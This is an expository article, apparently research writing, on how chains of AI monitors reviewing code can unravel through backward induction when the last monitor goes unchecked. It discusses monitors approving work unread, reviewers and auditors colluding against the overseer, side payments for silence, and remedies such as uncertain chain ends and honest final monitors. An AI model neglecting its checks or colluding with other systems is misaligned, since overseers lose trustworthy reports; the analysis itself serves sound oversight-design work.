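# Backward induction and collusion in chains of AI systems monitoring each other

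## Chains of AI monitors and the game theory they call for

A monitoring chain is a series of AI systems in which each one checks the one before it. In software development, for example, an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with tools and little supervision) writes code. A second model reviews the code and reports any faults it finds. A third model, which nobody audits, checks some of the reviews against the code and reports any that let bad code through.

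In this chain, the agent that writes the code is the worker, and the reviewer and the auditor are the monitors. The auditor is the last monitor, so nobody checks its work. The overseer is the person or organisation that set up the chain and wants honest reports from it. Every monitor must check the level below and report truthfully what it found. This takes at least computing time, because an auditor can hardly tell whether a review was honest without redoing much of it. The open question about such chains is whether the weakness at the unchecked end stays there or spreads back to the worker.

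People cannot do all the checking themselves because there is too much to read. According to GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, the company's Copilot tool has carried out more than 60 million code reviews, after growing tenfold in under a year, and more than one in five reviews on the site now involve an agent. One developer can start a dozen agent sessions in a morning, but their colleagues have no more time to review the results than before. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes the same shift inside Google, where reviewing and integrating code is now the slow step in shipping software.

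Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ran into this problem when its code output per engineer grew by 200% in a year. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes its response, a team of agents that search each proposed change for bugs, verify what they find and rank it by severity. The share of changes that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong. The second figure covers only what the agents reported. This kind of verification removes false alarms but cannot catch bugs that no agent reported, so an auditor of the reviews would have to look for those.

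A person still approves every change under Anthropic's system, so that chain ends with a human. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that most chains don't need to end that way. People reviewing agent-written code tend to approve it because it looks right and passes the tests. The paper proposes using an independent agent as the reviewer, with people stepping in only when an agent flags doubt or the change is high-risk. An AI would then be the last monitor for most changes.

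The worry about last monitors is much older than computers. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who will guard the guards themselves, and had in mind the guards whom suspicious husbands set over their wives. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the lecture with which the economist accepted a Nobel prize, set Juvenal against Plato, in whose *Republic* one speaker finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. If guardians do need guards, those guards need guards too, and "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". (Hurwicz thought the position less hopeless than this, partly because some guardians are honest.)

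A finite chain avoids the endless regress by stopping somewhere. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of AI evaluation, points out that even a short chain rests on an evaluator whose ability to judge nobody has certified. That problem concerns what evaluators can perceive. Juvenal's guards could see perfectly well, and the trouble was their incentives. Game theory is the natural tool for studying this second problem.

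### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. The parties are called players. A strategy is a player's full plan for every situation that might arise, and a payoff is a number that expresses how much a player prefers a given result. For people, payoffs often stand for money. It is harder to say what they stand for with a language model, but the mathematics requires only that a system act as though it preferred some results to others.

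The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. The police question two prisoners separately, and each can either stay silent (cooperate) or inform on the other (defect). The table gives a player's own payoff.

| Player's own choice | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 3 to 5 by switching alone.

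AI systems with nearly the same aims can still fall into such traps. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part. The service is only as good as the weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the whole service, plus a bonus of 4 for the agent with the lower-quality part, or 2 each if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, and the other's best reply is then to drop to 5. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2 and the service is worthless. The same collapse happens on a longer quality scale, even if the bonus is a tiny fraction of what each agent would get at the highest quality. A less contrived version of the bonus arises in a monitoring chain when a monitor shares nearly all of the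 overseer's aims but would still save the effort of a check if it could.

Hurwicz also warns that designers setting up a game tend to list only the moves their rules permit, while players can choose forbidden moves too. For example, the instructions to a reviewing model may provide for two reports, "fault found" and "no fault found", but a complete list of moves must also include reporting "no fault found" without having looked.

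### Reasoning back from the last round

Backward induction is a way to analyze games in which players move one after another. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, define it as a technique that first finds the best choices at the last moves of a game, then takes those choices as given to find the best choices at the moves before them, and so on back to the beginning.

David Hume used this reasoning long before it had a name, in a story that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* retells. Two neighbouring farmers have corn that ripens on different days, and each needs the other's help with the harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens later must decide today whether to help. With the payoffs above, a neighbour who has been helped will get 3 for returning the favour tomorrow and 5 for staying at home, so the neighbour will stay at home and the helper will get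 0. Refusing to help brings 1, so the farmer refuses, and both lose their harvests.

Two players play the prisoner's dilemma ten times, choosing simultaneously in each round, and both know there will be exactly ten rounds. Repetition can encourage cooperation by letting players punish a defection in a later round, but no round follows the tenth, so both defect in it and get 1 point each, whatever happened earlier. In round nine, each player can therefore count on 1 point from round ten, whatever they do now. Including that point, cooperating brings a total of 4 if the other player cooperates and 1 if the other defects, while defecting brings 6 or 2, so both defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, with one more guaranteed point added to every total, so both players defect in all ten rounds.

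| Round | Certain to follow | Total if the player cooperates now | Total if the player defects now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3 or 0 | 5 or 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 or 1 | 6 or 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 or 2 | 7 or 3 |
| 1 | 9 | 12 or 9 | 14 or 10 |

In each pair of totals, the larger one applies if the other player cooperates in that round. The players end with 10 points each, but they would have had 30 each if both had always cooperated. This spread of failure from the last step back to the first is called unravelling. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, constant defection is the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium. This means it is the only pair of plans that remain best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches.

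Cooperation breaks down because the players know which round is last. Suppose instead that after every round there is a probability *p* of another, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Cooperating is worth 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + ..., or 3/(1 − *p*). Defecting at once is worth 5 now and 1 in each later round, or 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating is worth at least as much when *p* is one half or more, so with these payoffs cooperation is then an equilibrium, though constant defection is one as well.

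The ten-round result also depends on strong assumptions about the players. Each must choose its best option at every point, be certain that the other will too, and be certain that the other shares this certainty. A slight doubt can make cooperation sensible for much of the game. People who play long games of known length mostly cooperate until the last few rounds, but how AI models play them has to be determined by experiment.

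A monitoring chain differs from the ten-round prisoner's dilemma because a different system acts at each step, so retaliation plays no part. The reviewer might still do its job because the auditor could catch any neglect. But no system checks the auditor, just as no round follows round ten. If the auditor therefore does nothing, the reviewer can neglect its job without being caught, and the agent that writes the code can then misbehave undetected. How far this reasoning holds depends on things the prisoner's dilemma leaves out, including how much effort each job takes and whether the auditor can tell that it comes last.

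### Neglect, collusion and shared blind spots

Suppose a serious flaw reaches the customers even though the reviewer and the auditor both reported no problems. The reviewer may have approved the code without reading it, because reading it took effort and an audit was unlikely, and the auditor may have skipped the audit because nobody would find out. In this case of neglect, each monitor did what was best for itself given what it expected the other to do, and the two made no agreement.

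The reviewer may instead have found the flaw and kept quiet as a favour to the agent that wrote the code. That would be collusion, in which two or more systems act together against the overseer. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) uses the usual definition from economics, in which several parties coordinate to depart from the rules for their own advantage and at the expense of others. Collusion can be explicit, through messages or agreements, or tacit, when the parties only observe and match each other's moves. Often one party gives another something of value for its silence, which is called a side payment. Juvenal's guards failed in this way, because the shrewd wife in the poem begins by winning them over.

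Collusion is cooperation that somebody else does not want. The two prisoners do well by cooperating, but the police, who act as the overseer, want them to defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld make the same point about AI systems that set prices, which people want to compete. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats collusion separately from miscoordination and conflict, and includes petrol pricing in Germany as an example. Idowu and colleagues list several conditions that favour collusion, including a small number of parties who meet repeatedly and can observe one another, clear gains to share, and weak outside monitoring. A reviewer and an auditor that handle thousands of changes between them could easily meet the first condition, and there is no monitoring beyond the auditor.

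There is also an innocent explanation for the flaw. Both monitors may have done their duty and missed it, because they share a blind spot. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) warns of this when a single model family both writes and reviews the code: the chance that both models miss a fault then comes close to the chance that either one does, when it ought to be the product of the two. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the relation out for two models judging false claims. If the models wrongly accept such claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then both accept the same false claim at the rate

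*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent errors would coincide in 0.5% of cases, and errors that overlap as much as possible would coincide in 5%. Across 15 models, read through simple classifiers trained on their internal activity, choosing models from different families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced joint acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, joint acceptance was slightly higher across families than within them.

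Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, got a more encouraging result with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of software work. Two reviews by the model that wrote the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come as much from the second model's ability as from its being different.

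An overseer who sees only approvals cannot easily tell these failures apart. Song also describes a pilot with a worker, a verifier and a director, in which the later stages could read the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. Song attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with what they are shown, but neglect or collusion would have left much the same record.

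The remedies, though, have little in common. To address a shared blind spot, the overseer needs more capable or more varied models, or a written specification to check the code against, because penalties cannot help a monitor find what it is unable to detect. The subject here is therefore neglect and collusion, which both depend on what a monitor stands to gain. Cutting all communication between the reviewer and the auditor would make collusion harder but would not reduce neglect, which needs no partner. A heavier penalty for neglect could get the reviewer to do its job if the auditor is reliable, but it would also give the reviewer reason to offer the auditor more for its silence.

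## Why a chain with a known last monitor comes apart

Suppose the overseer of the code-writing chain adds a third monitor, an inspector that redoes some of the auditor's audits. The inspector is now the last monitor.

Each monitor loses *c* = 1 by doing its duty. It can avoid this loss by neglecting its duty, for instance by approving everything unread. If the next monitor does its duty, it will catch the neglect with probability *d* = 0.5, and the neglectful monitor will receive a penalty of *P* = 10. If the next monitor is also neglectful, it will catch nothing.

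A monitor that expects the next one to do its duty is better off doing its own, because neglect brings an average loss of 0.5 × 10 = 5, while duty brings a loss of only 1. An overseer might well conclude from these numbers that the chain is sound.

The inspector, however, has no next monitor. It loses 1 by doing its duty and nothing by neglecting it, so it neglects it. The auditor can work this out in advance. An idle inspector catches nobody, so the auditor's expected loss from neglect is 0 instead of 5, and the auditor neglects its duty too, which saves it 1. The reviewer expects the auditor to be idle, so it also neglects its duty. If cutting corners saves the worker 1 too, the worker cuts corners, because nobody will read the code.

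Neglect at every level is the game's only equilibrium, and neither a heavier penalty nor better detection would change that. The expected loss from neglect is the chance that the next monitor does its duty, times the detection probability *d*, times the penalty *P*. If the next monitor is certain to neglect its duty, the expected loss is zero whatever the values of *d* and *P*. Lengthening the chain would not help either, because a fourth monitor would give the inspector a reason to work only if the fourth monitor had one itself.

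Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, analyses a similar chain. One agent decides whether to commit a crime, a monitor decides whether to pay for an investigation of that agent, a second monitor can then investigate the first, and so on without end. Monitors in this chain are tempted to accuse somebody without evidence to collect a reward, whereas the reviewer is tempted to approve code without reading it. As a step towards a theorem about bribes, Strulovici proves that if any one monitor never investigates truthfully, neither does any monitor before it. Unravelling can therefore start in the middle of a chain. If everybody knows that the sixth of ten monitors never investigates truthfully, the first five have nothing to fear, however diligent the last four are.

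*Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (Strulovici, 2020) introduces a general result with a more familiar case, drug testing in sport. The authorities take two blood samples from an athlete. One laboratory tests the first, and if the result is positive, another laboratory tests the second. There is no third sample to check the second laboratory's report against. If that laboratory would gain from convicting or clearing the athlete, it can report whatever suits it, and if it has no preference, it has no reason to pay for the test. Its report therefore carries no information about the blood. Knowing this, the first laboratory has no reason to report truthfully either.

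The same thing happens with 1,000 samples, or any number with a known upper limit. Strulovici proves that when self-interested investigators must spend their own resources to test such evidence, use it up by testing, and report publicly one after another, no scheme of rewards and penalties based on their reports will get any of them to investigate. The expectation that the samples would eventually run low is enough to stop them, even though nobody ever tests one. In the code-writing chain, an overseer might try rewarding the monitors whenever their reports agree, but they can all report "no fault found" without looking.

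### The premises, and how some of them fail

The argument for unravelling rests on six premises:

- Doing its duty has a net cost for each monitor.
- A monitor's only motive for doing its duty is what the next level will do.
- Everybody knows where the chain ends.
- Each monitor knows its own place in the chain.
- No evidence from outside the chain reveals the truth.
- All the players reason in this way and expect the others to do so.

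Whether people or AI models really do reason in this way is an empirical matter. The other premises are partly in the overseer's hands.

Levine and Modica (2016), in *Peer discipline and incentives within groups*, study groups whose members discipline each other, and argue that punishment "cannot have a definite end". In their model, each member first audits a neighbour's conduct. In the next round, each member checks whether the neighbour carried out the previous audit, and so on. After every round there is some chance that the game stops, so no member can be sure that its audit is the last. The group chooses this chance. If it is too high, members have too little to fear from neglect, and if it is too low, there is too much auditing and punishment.

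Computer scientists have run into the same difficulty with secret sharing, in which several parties each hold a piece of a secret and must pool them. According to *Scalable Mechanisms for Rational Secret Sharing* (2012), the difficulty can arise even when the end is very distant. Any player could break the protocol's cryptography given enough time, so everyone can name a round by which the protocol will be over. A self-interested player who reasons back from that round has no incentive to follow the protocol even in round one. The proposed solution is to give some players longer lists of data than others, so that a player near the end of its list still can't be confident that the next round is the last.

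Arranging the monitors in a circle also removes the last monitor. Hurwicz imagines a first guard who watches a treasure, a second who watches the first and a third who watches the second, while the first also watches the third. In the code-writing chain, the reviewer would have to check the inspector as well as the code. If every monitor expects the next to do its duty, neglect lowers each one's payoff by 5 on average. Doing its duty lowers a monitor's payoff by less, even if the reviewer's extra job doubles its reduction from 1 to 2. It is therefore an equilibrium for every monitor to do its duty, but it is also an equilibrium for all of them to neglect it, because neglect doesn't lower a monitor's payoff if the next one is expected to be idle.

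Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026), in *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, find a similar trade-off in teams whose members evaluate each other's work. Mutual evaluation can lower the payments needed to keep everybody working, but it leaves several equilibria, some bad. A circle of monitors also gives each one some leverage over its own monitor, which is why Strulovici considers such circles open to collusion.

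Even when a monitor knows the length of the chain, it may not know its position. If the inspector cannot tell whether it is the inspector or the auditor, it cannot conclude that nobody will check its work.

Outside evidence can give the last monitor something to lose. For instance, faulty code may crash on a customer's computer, and the overseer may trace the fault back through the approvals. If an idle inspector has a 0.1 chance of being exposed this way, its expected loss from neglect is 0.1 × 10 = 1, the same as its loss from doing its duty. If the chance is any higher, the inspector will do its duty, which gives the auditor, the reviewer and the worker reason to do theirs.

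Hurwicz gives two examples of this kind of ending. Voters can throw out an elected official who tolerates corrupt subordinates, and a device that slashes the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit needs no guard. Economists have sometimes taken outside evidence for granted. Gary Becker and George Stigler's 1974 study of corrupt enforcement officers assumes that signals about the officers' conduct arrive from somewhere, and Strulovici objects that this does not explain who produces the signals or why anyone should trust them.

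Unlike a blood sample, code is not used up when someone examines it. Strulovici shows that when evidence is reproducible, such as a mathematical proof anyone can recheck, suitable incentives can make self-interested investigators truthful. Investigators gain if later findings support their reports and lose if they contradict them, and the investigation stops once the reports point strongly enough in one direction. But this requires an unlimited supply of possible investigators. A chain of three monitors still has a last one, even though a fourth could read the same code.

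### When duty costs nothing

The remaining two premises are that doing its duty leaves a monitor worse off on balance, and that a monitor has no motive to do it beyond the next level's check. Checking code takes computing time, but the overseer pays for that. The work leaves the monitor worse off only if the monitor acts as though it preferred less work, and some models may have no such preference.

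If *c* is 0 and the other numbers stay the same, the inspector gets the same payoff whether or not it does its duty. If it does, the auditor expects to lose 5 by neglecting its own duty and nothing by doing it, so the auditor does its duty, and so does the reviewer. Honest reporting throughout the chain is therefore an equilibrium. But if the inspector neglects its duty, the auditor loses nothing either way, and everyone neglecting their duty remains an equilibrium. Backward induction no longer gives a unique answer, because it starts from the inspector's choice and both options are equally good.

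A well-known result about repeated games depends on a similar point. Cooperation unravels in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma because a single round has only one equilibrium, which leaves the players no choice about how to play the last round. Benoît and Krishna proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985) that under weak conditions, long games of known length can have equilibria with almost any average payoffs, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure for itself whatever the others did. The main condition, as they restate it in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1998), is that each player does better in some equilibria of a single round than in others.

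For example, suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma have a third option, withdrawing. If both withdraw, each gets −2, and if only one does, both get −3. The other payoffs stay the same: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. A single round now has two equilibria, mutual defection and mutual withdrawal. Mutual withdrawal is an equilibrium because a player who abandons it alone drops from −2 to −3.

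If the players meet for exactly two rounds, they can plan to cooperate in round one, then defect in round two if both cooperated and withdraw if either did not. A player who keeps to the plan gets 3 + 1 = 4, while one who defects in round one gets 5 − 2 = 3. So both cooperate in round one, even though they know round two is the last. The threat to withdraw is credible because a player who expects the other to withdraw can't do better than to withdraw too. In a ten-round game, a similar plan can sustain cooperation for nine rounds and give each player 28 points, compared with 10 in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

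Benoît and Krishna describe this as a long game followed by an "end-game" in which the players have enough to lose. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, showed that not every player needs two equilibrium payoffs at the outset. A threat against one player who has them can be used to create a threat against a second, and so on through the group.

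In the monitoring chain, the inspector's decision is the end-game. When doing its duty doesn't lower the inspector's payoff, both of its choices are optimal for it, but the payoff of an auditor that has neglected its duty differs by 5 between them. This difference acts as a threat against the auditor. Unlike the players of the two-round game, the inspector doesn't need to remember what happened earlier, because an honest check harms only an auditor that has something to hide.

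However, this escape from unravelling depends on a tie between duty and neglect, which even a tiny cost or preference would break. Strulovici assumes only that investigating has some positive cost, however small. If duty costs the inspector 0.001, it prefers neglect, and the rest of the chain unravels. An equally small preference for doing the job as instructed would instead make it choose duty and save the chain. Only the sign of the net cost matters at the last step, so a slightly lazy monitor is as bad as a very lazy one.

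The last monitor must also have no preference about what it reports. Suppose checking takes no effort, but the inspector slightly favours approval because an objection would delay a task that the overseer wants finished. It will then approve the audits whatever it finds, so the auditor again faces no consequences for a bad audit.

### When the last monitor may be honest

Some monitors may do their duty even when no one would punish them for neglecting it. Hurwicz calls such monitors "intervenors", people whose own standards rule out corruption and who have the power to discipline those below them. Judges are the main example. Hurwicz acknowledges that intervenors may be rare, but their rarity matters less than one might expect.

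Let *q* be the chance that the inspector is honest by disposition, and suppose that otherwise it neglects its duty as before. An auditor that neglects its own duty now expects to lose *q* × 0.5 × 10, or 5*q*. Duty costs 1, so neglect no longer pays once *q* reaches 0.2. In general, the auditor does its duty when

*q* ≥ *c*/(*dP*).

The reviewer's incentives then change much more than the auditor's, because the reviewer now faces an auditor that will certainly do its duty rather than an inspector that might be honest. The reviewer's expected loss from neglect rises from 0 to 5. The same is true of the worker. Backward induction now spreads honesty down the chain, even though the inspector it starts from may well be idle.

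| Chance *q* that the inspector is honest | Auditor's expected loss from neglect | Auditor's choice | Reviewer's expected loss from neglect | Reviewer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Neglect | 0 | Neglect |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | Neglect | 0 | Neglect |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | Duty | 5 | Duty |
| 1 | 5 | Duty | 5 | Duty |

Penalties are useful again in this setting. If *P* rises from 10 to 100, the threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.02, so an overseer who can't find a more trustworthy inspector can raise the penalty instead. With *P* at 10, halving the chance of detection doubles the threshold to 0.4. When *dP* is smaller than *c*, even a perfectly honest inspector can't make it worthwhile for the auditor to do its duty. Strulovici derives a closely related condition for the chain of accusers, in which a monitor investigates truthfully only if the chance that the next one does so, times the chance of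 detection, times the penalty, is at least the cost of investigating.

Below the threshold, a longer chain does not help. Suppose every monitor, not only the inspector, has a 0.1 chance of being honest. A self-interested auditor neglects its duty, because its expected loss is 0.5. A self-interested reviewer therefore also faces a monitor that does its duty only one time in ten, and makes the same choice. The calculation is the same at every level, so only the honest monitors would do their duty, whether the chain had three monitors or a hundred.

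The auditor acts on what it believes about the inspector, and that belief can be wrong in either direction. As Strulovici points out, an honest second laboratory does nothing to discipline the first if everyone believes it is corrupt. A corrupt second laboratory can keep the first one honest as long as people trust it, even though its reports are worthless.

Using copies of one model at every level may weaken the deterrent. An auditor inclined to neglect its duty has some reason to expect that an inspector built from the same model is too, so its estimate of *q* may be well below the overseer's. The auditors with high estimates of *q* would mostly be honest ones, which need no deterrent. An inspector of a different kind, with a separate reputation for honesty, would be a better deterrent.

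The result is stronger still if the end of the chain is certain to be reliable. In the model of Ichihashi and colleagues, a lead engineer or scientist knows one part of a project at first hand, without extra effort. Team members work on other parts, and the closer two parts are to each other, the more the findings on one reveal about the other. The leader can therefore judge the member whose work is closest to their own, and sets that member's pay so that shirking leaves the member worse off whatever the rest of the team does. That member's report is then credible enough for the leader to use in disciplining the next member, whose report can be used to discipline the one after, and so on.

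Ichihashi and colleagues require universal effort in this arrangement to be the only outcome left after the players rule out every choice that is bad for them whatever the others do, then every choice that is bad given what remains, and so on. This is a stricter requirement than being an equilibrium. The cheapest contract that meets it is a chain of evaluation running outward from the leader. The chain with an idle inspector has the same shape but starts from an end that nobody can rely on, and ruling out bad choices in the same way leaves only neglect.

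### The chain compared with a finitely repeated game

Both the chain and the ten-round prisoner's dilemma unravel from a known end, but the incentives differ. In any single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. In the chain, only the last monitor is in that position. The auditor and the reviewer would rather do their duty, by a margin of 5 to 1, as long as they can count on the next level.

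This makes the chain easier to repair than the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An honest inspector is enough to restore the whole chain, because its report depends on what the auditor did. If a rule forced both players to cooperate in round ten of the prisoner's dilemma, each would get 3 points in that round whatever happened before it. Neither would then have anything to lose by defecting in round nine, so both would defect in that round and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier one.

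In other respects the chain is more fragile. Players in a repeated game can build a reputation for cooperating, but each monitor acts only once and has no later move in which to use one. The only punishment it faces comes from the next level's check.

Benoît and Krishna consider long games in which each player may, with some small probability, turn out near the end to be indifferent among all outcomes. An indifferent player loses nothing by rewarding or punishing the others. In a long enough game, even a very small chance of meeting such a player can sustain cooperation, because so many rounds are at stake. But in the chain, each monitor risks only one penalty of fixed size, so a chance below 0.2 that a monitor is honest has no effect on the self-interested monitors, however long the chain is.

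The reasoning behind unravelling is also more secure in the chain than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player who sees the other cooperate in round one has seen a move that backward induction rules out, and may reasonably wonder whether the other will follow it later. The auditor needs to predict only the inspector, which has not acted yet. If the reviewer is surprisingly diligent, the auditor learns little about the inspector, unless the reviewer and inspector are copies of the same model.

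Real AI monitors handle many cases, and the same reviewer may be at work tomorrow. Whether this brings reputation back depends on who can see what the monitors do. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which one agent at a time can give up something to provide a larger benefit to another, and no two agents meet twice. If the number of rounds is known, never helping is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, even when all conduct is public. If the game has no end and all conduct is public, agents that care enough about the future can sustain mutual help. But if only the two agents involved can see whether one helped the other, never helping is again the only such equilibrium, even in an endless game. An unchecked inspector is in a similar position however many audits it handles, because the overseer has no record to distinguish a diligent inspector from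 an idle one.

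## Whether people and AI models reason back from a known end

Neglect spreads from the inspector down to the worker only if the players in between reason backward and expect the players above them to do the same. Game theorists have argued since the 1980s over whether even perfectly rational players would reason this way. There is now a fair amount of experimental evidence on the separate question of whether people and AI models do.

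Much of the theoretical dispute concerns the centipede game, which comes from Rosenthal's *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981). Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. Asheim and Brunnschweiler's *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* (2022) uses a version with three moves, shown here with players called Ann and Bob.

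| Move | Player | Result of stopping | Result of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | Ann 2, Bob 0 | Bob moves |
| 2 | Bob | Ann 1, Bob 3 | Ann moves again |
| 3 | Ann | Ann 4, Bob 2 | Ann 3, Bob 5 |

At the third move, Ann does better to stop, because she gets 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing. Bob expects this, so he stops at the second move and takes 3 instead of 2. Ann therefore stops at the first move. She gets 2 and Bob gets nothing, although both would have gotten more by reaching the third move.

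### The argument over unexpected moves

Aumann (1995) proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* that players reach the backward-induction outcome whenever they have common knowledge of rationality. Common knowledge of rationality means that all players are rational, all know that all are rational, all know that all know it, and so on without end. The theorem covers games in which players move one at a time and see every earlier move.

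The method already had critics by then. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Backward induction in games*, dates the criticism from the late 1980s and names Philip Pettit, Philip Reny and Ken Binmore among the critics. They object that if Ann passes at the first move, Bob has just watched her do something that the theory rules out for a rational player, so he may doubt that she will stop at the third move. If he thinks there is a one-in-three chance that she will pass again, passing is worth ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 5 = 3 to him, as much as stopping. Ann can anticipate this, and if she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that Bob will pass, passing is worth ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4 = 2 to her, also as much as stopping. With slightly higher chances, passing at the first move is better for her than stopping, even though the theory rules it out.

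Asheim and Brunnschweiler call this the backward induction paradox. They credit Pettit and Robert Sugden with the version for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which one player cooperates early to signal that they are willing to keep cooperating, and the other cooperates in return for a while.

Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, calls the objection unsound and offers a proof that avoids it. The proof assumes only that players act rationally at the moves that play reaches. Suppose the third move were the last one that play could reach. Bob would then know at the second move that if he passed, Ann would stop and leave him with 2, when he could have had 3. A rational Bob would not pass, so play cannot reach the third move. By the same reasoning, it cannot reach the second, because Ann would be giving up 2 for 1.

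Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, accepts that such theorems follow from their assumptions but thinks the assumptions leave out what matters. Binmore argues that a rational player stops because of what would happen after a pass, but a pass would be evidence of irrationality, which the other player would be foolish to ignore. For a similar three-move game, Binmore also defends an equilibrium in which the first player stops but the second would have passed with probability one third. The first player is then indifferent between stopping and passing, so rationality does not require stopping.

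The dispute matters less for AI monitors than it may seem to. Common knowledge in Aumann's sense requires absolute certainty, which is stronger than belief with probability 1, and nobody has that kind of certainty about a language model. Rosenthal originally proposed a more practical approach, in which players should assign a probability to every later choice and reason backward from those probabilities. The auditor does this when it compares its estimate *q* of the inspector's honesty with the threshold of 0.2.

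### A monitor that finds an honest report

Bob learns something useful from Ann's first move only because Ann moves again. The reviewer does not, so an auditor that expects everyone to neglect their duty and then finds an honest review is not in Bob's position. Asheim and Brunnschweiler also analyse a version in which a third player, with the same payoffs as Ann, makes the last move. If Bob treats the two players' choices as independent, Ann's pass gives him no information about the third player. Passing then stops being a sensible choice first at the last move, then at the second, and then at the first, so backward induction holds in this version.

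Balkenborg and Winter (1994), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction*, looked for the weakest assumption that leads to backward induction when a different player makes each decision. They found that each player must know that the players who move later are rational, but that its beliefs about earlier players make no difference. So an honest report from lower in the chain gives the auditor no reason to do its duty, unless the inspector is a copy of the reviewer.

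With copies, one honest review can be enough to change the auditor's mind. Say the auditor gives a 0.1 chance that the model behind both the reviewer and the inspector is honest by disposition, and believes that a self-interested copy would turn in an honest review one time in five anyway. After it finds one honest review, the chance rises to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.36,

which is above the threshold of 0.2. The auditor now has a reason to do its duty. However, it had to check the review to find this out, so the discovery can only affect how it handles later cases.

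The chain lacks the other half of the paradox entirely. Ann can benefit from passing because Bob may respond by passing too. A self-interested reviewer gains nothing by making the auditor more diligent, so it has no reason to feign honesty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a further argument, about copies, for the prisoner's dilemma. Some philosophers hold that a player facing an exact replica should cooperate, because the two will act alike and mutual cooperation leaves both better off than mutual defection. Others reply that a player's choice does not cause the replica's, so defection is still better. When an auditor and an inspector are copies, even the first view supports neglect, because the auditor loses 1 if both do their duty and nothing if both neglect it.

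### How a slight doubt sustains cooperation

David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that cooperation can be rational for most of a long game if a player thinks there is a small chance that the other player is committed to tit for tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

A simplified calculation with the ten-round prisoner's dilemma shows where the result comes from. Against tit for tat, a player who cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth gets 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, while one who always defects gets 5 + 9 = 14. Against an opponent who always defects, a player who cooperates once and then gives up gets 9, while one who defects throughout gets 10. Trying cooperation therefore gains 18 if the opponent is committed to tit for tat and loses 1 if it is not, so it is worthwhile when the chance of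 commitment is above 1 in 19, or about 5%. In a game of 100 rounds, the threshold falls to 1 in 199.

A self-interested opponent can work this out too. If it defects in round one, it reveals that it isn't committed and can expect 5 followed by nine rounds of 1, a total of 14. If it behaves like tit for tat, eight rounds of mutual cooperation alone give it 24. So both players may cooperate even if neither is committed to it. Towards the end, too few rounds remain for pretending to be worthwhile, and cooperation breaks down.

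### How people play

The mathematician Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments around 1950, before the term "backward induction" was in use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither "tutored" nor "untutored" subjects played as backward induction predicts.

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran the first centipede experiment in 1992. Their players passed two piles of money back and forth for up to four or six moves, and both piles doubled with every pass. Under backward induction, every game should end at the first move, but only 37 of 662 did. McKelvey and Palfrey could explain the pattern with a model in which about 5% of players are altruists who always pass. The other players then have a reason to pass for a while, much as in the argument of Kreps and his co-authors. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists later experiments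 that found similar departures from backward induction with other payoffs, lengths, group sizes and kinds of participant.

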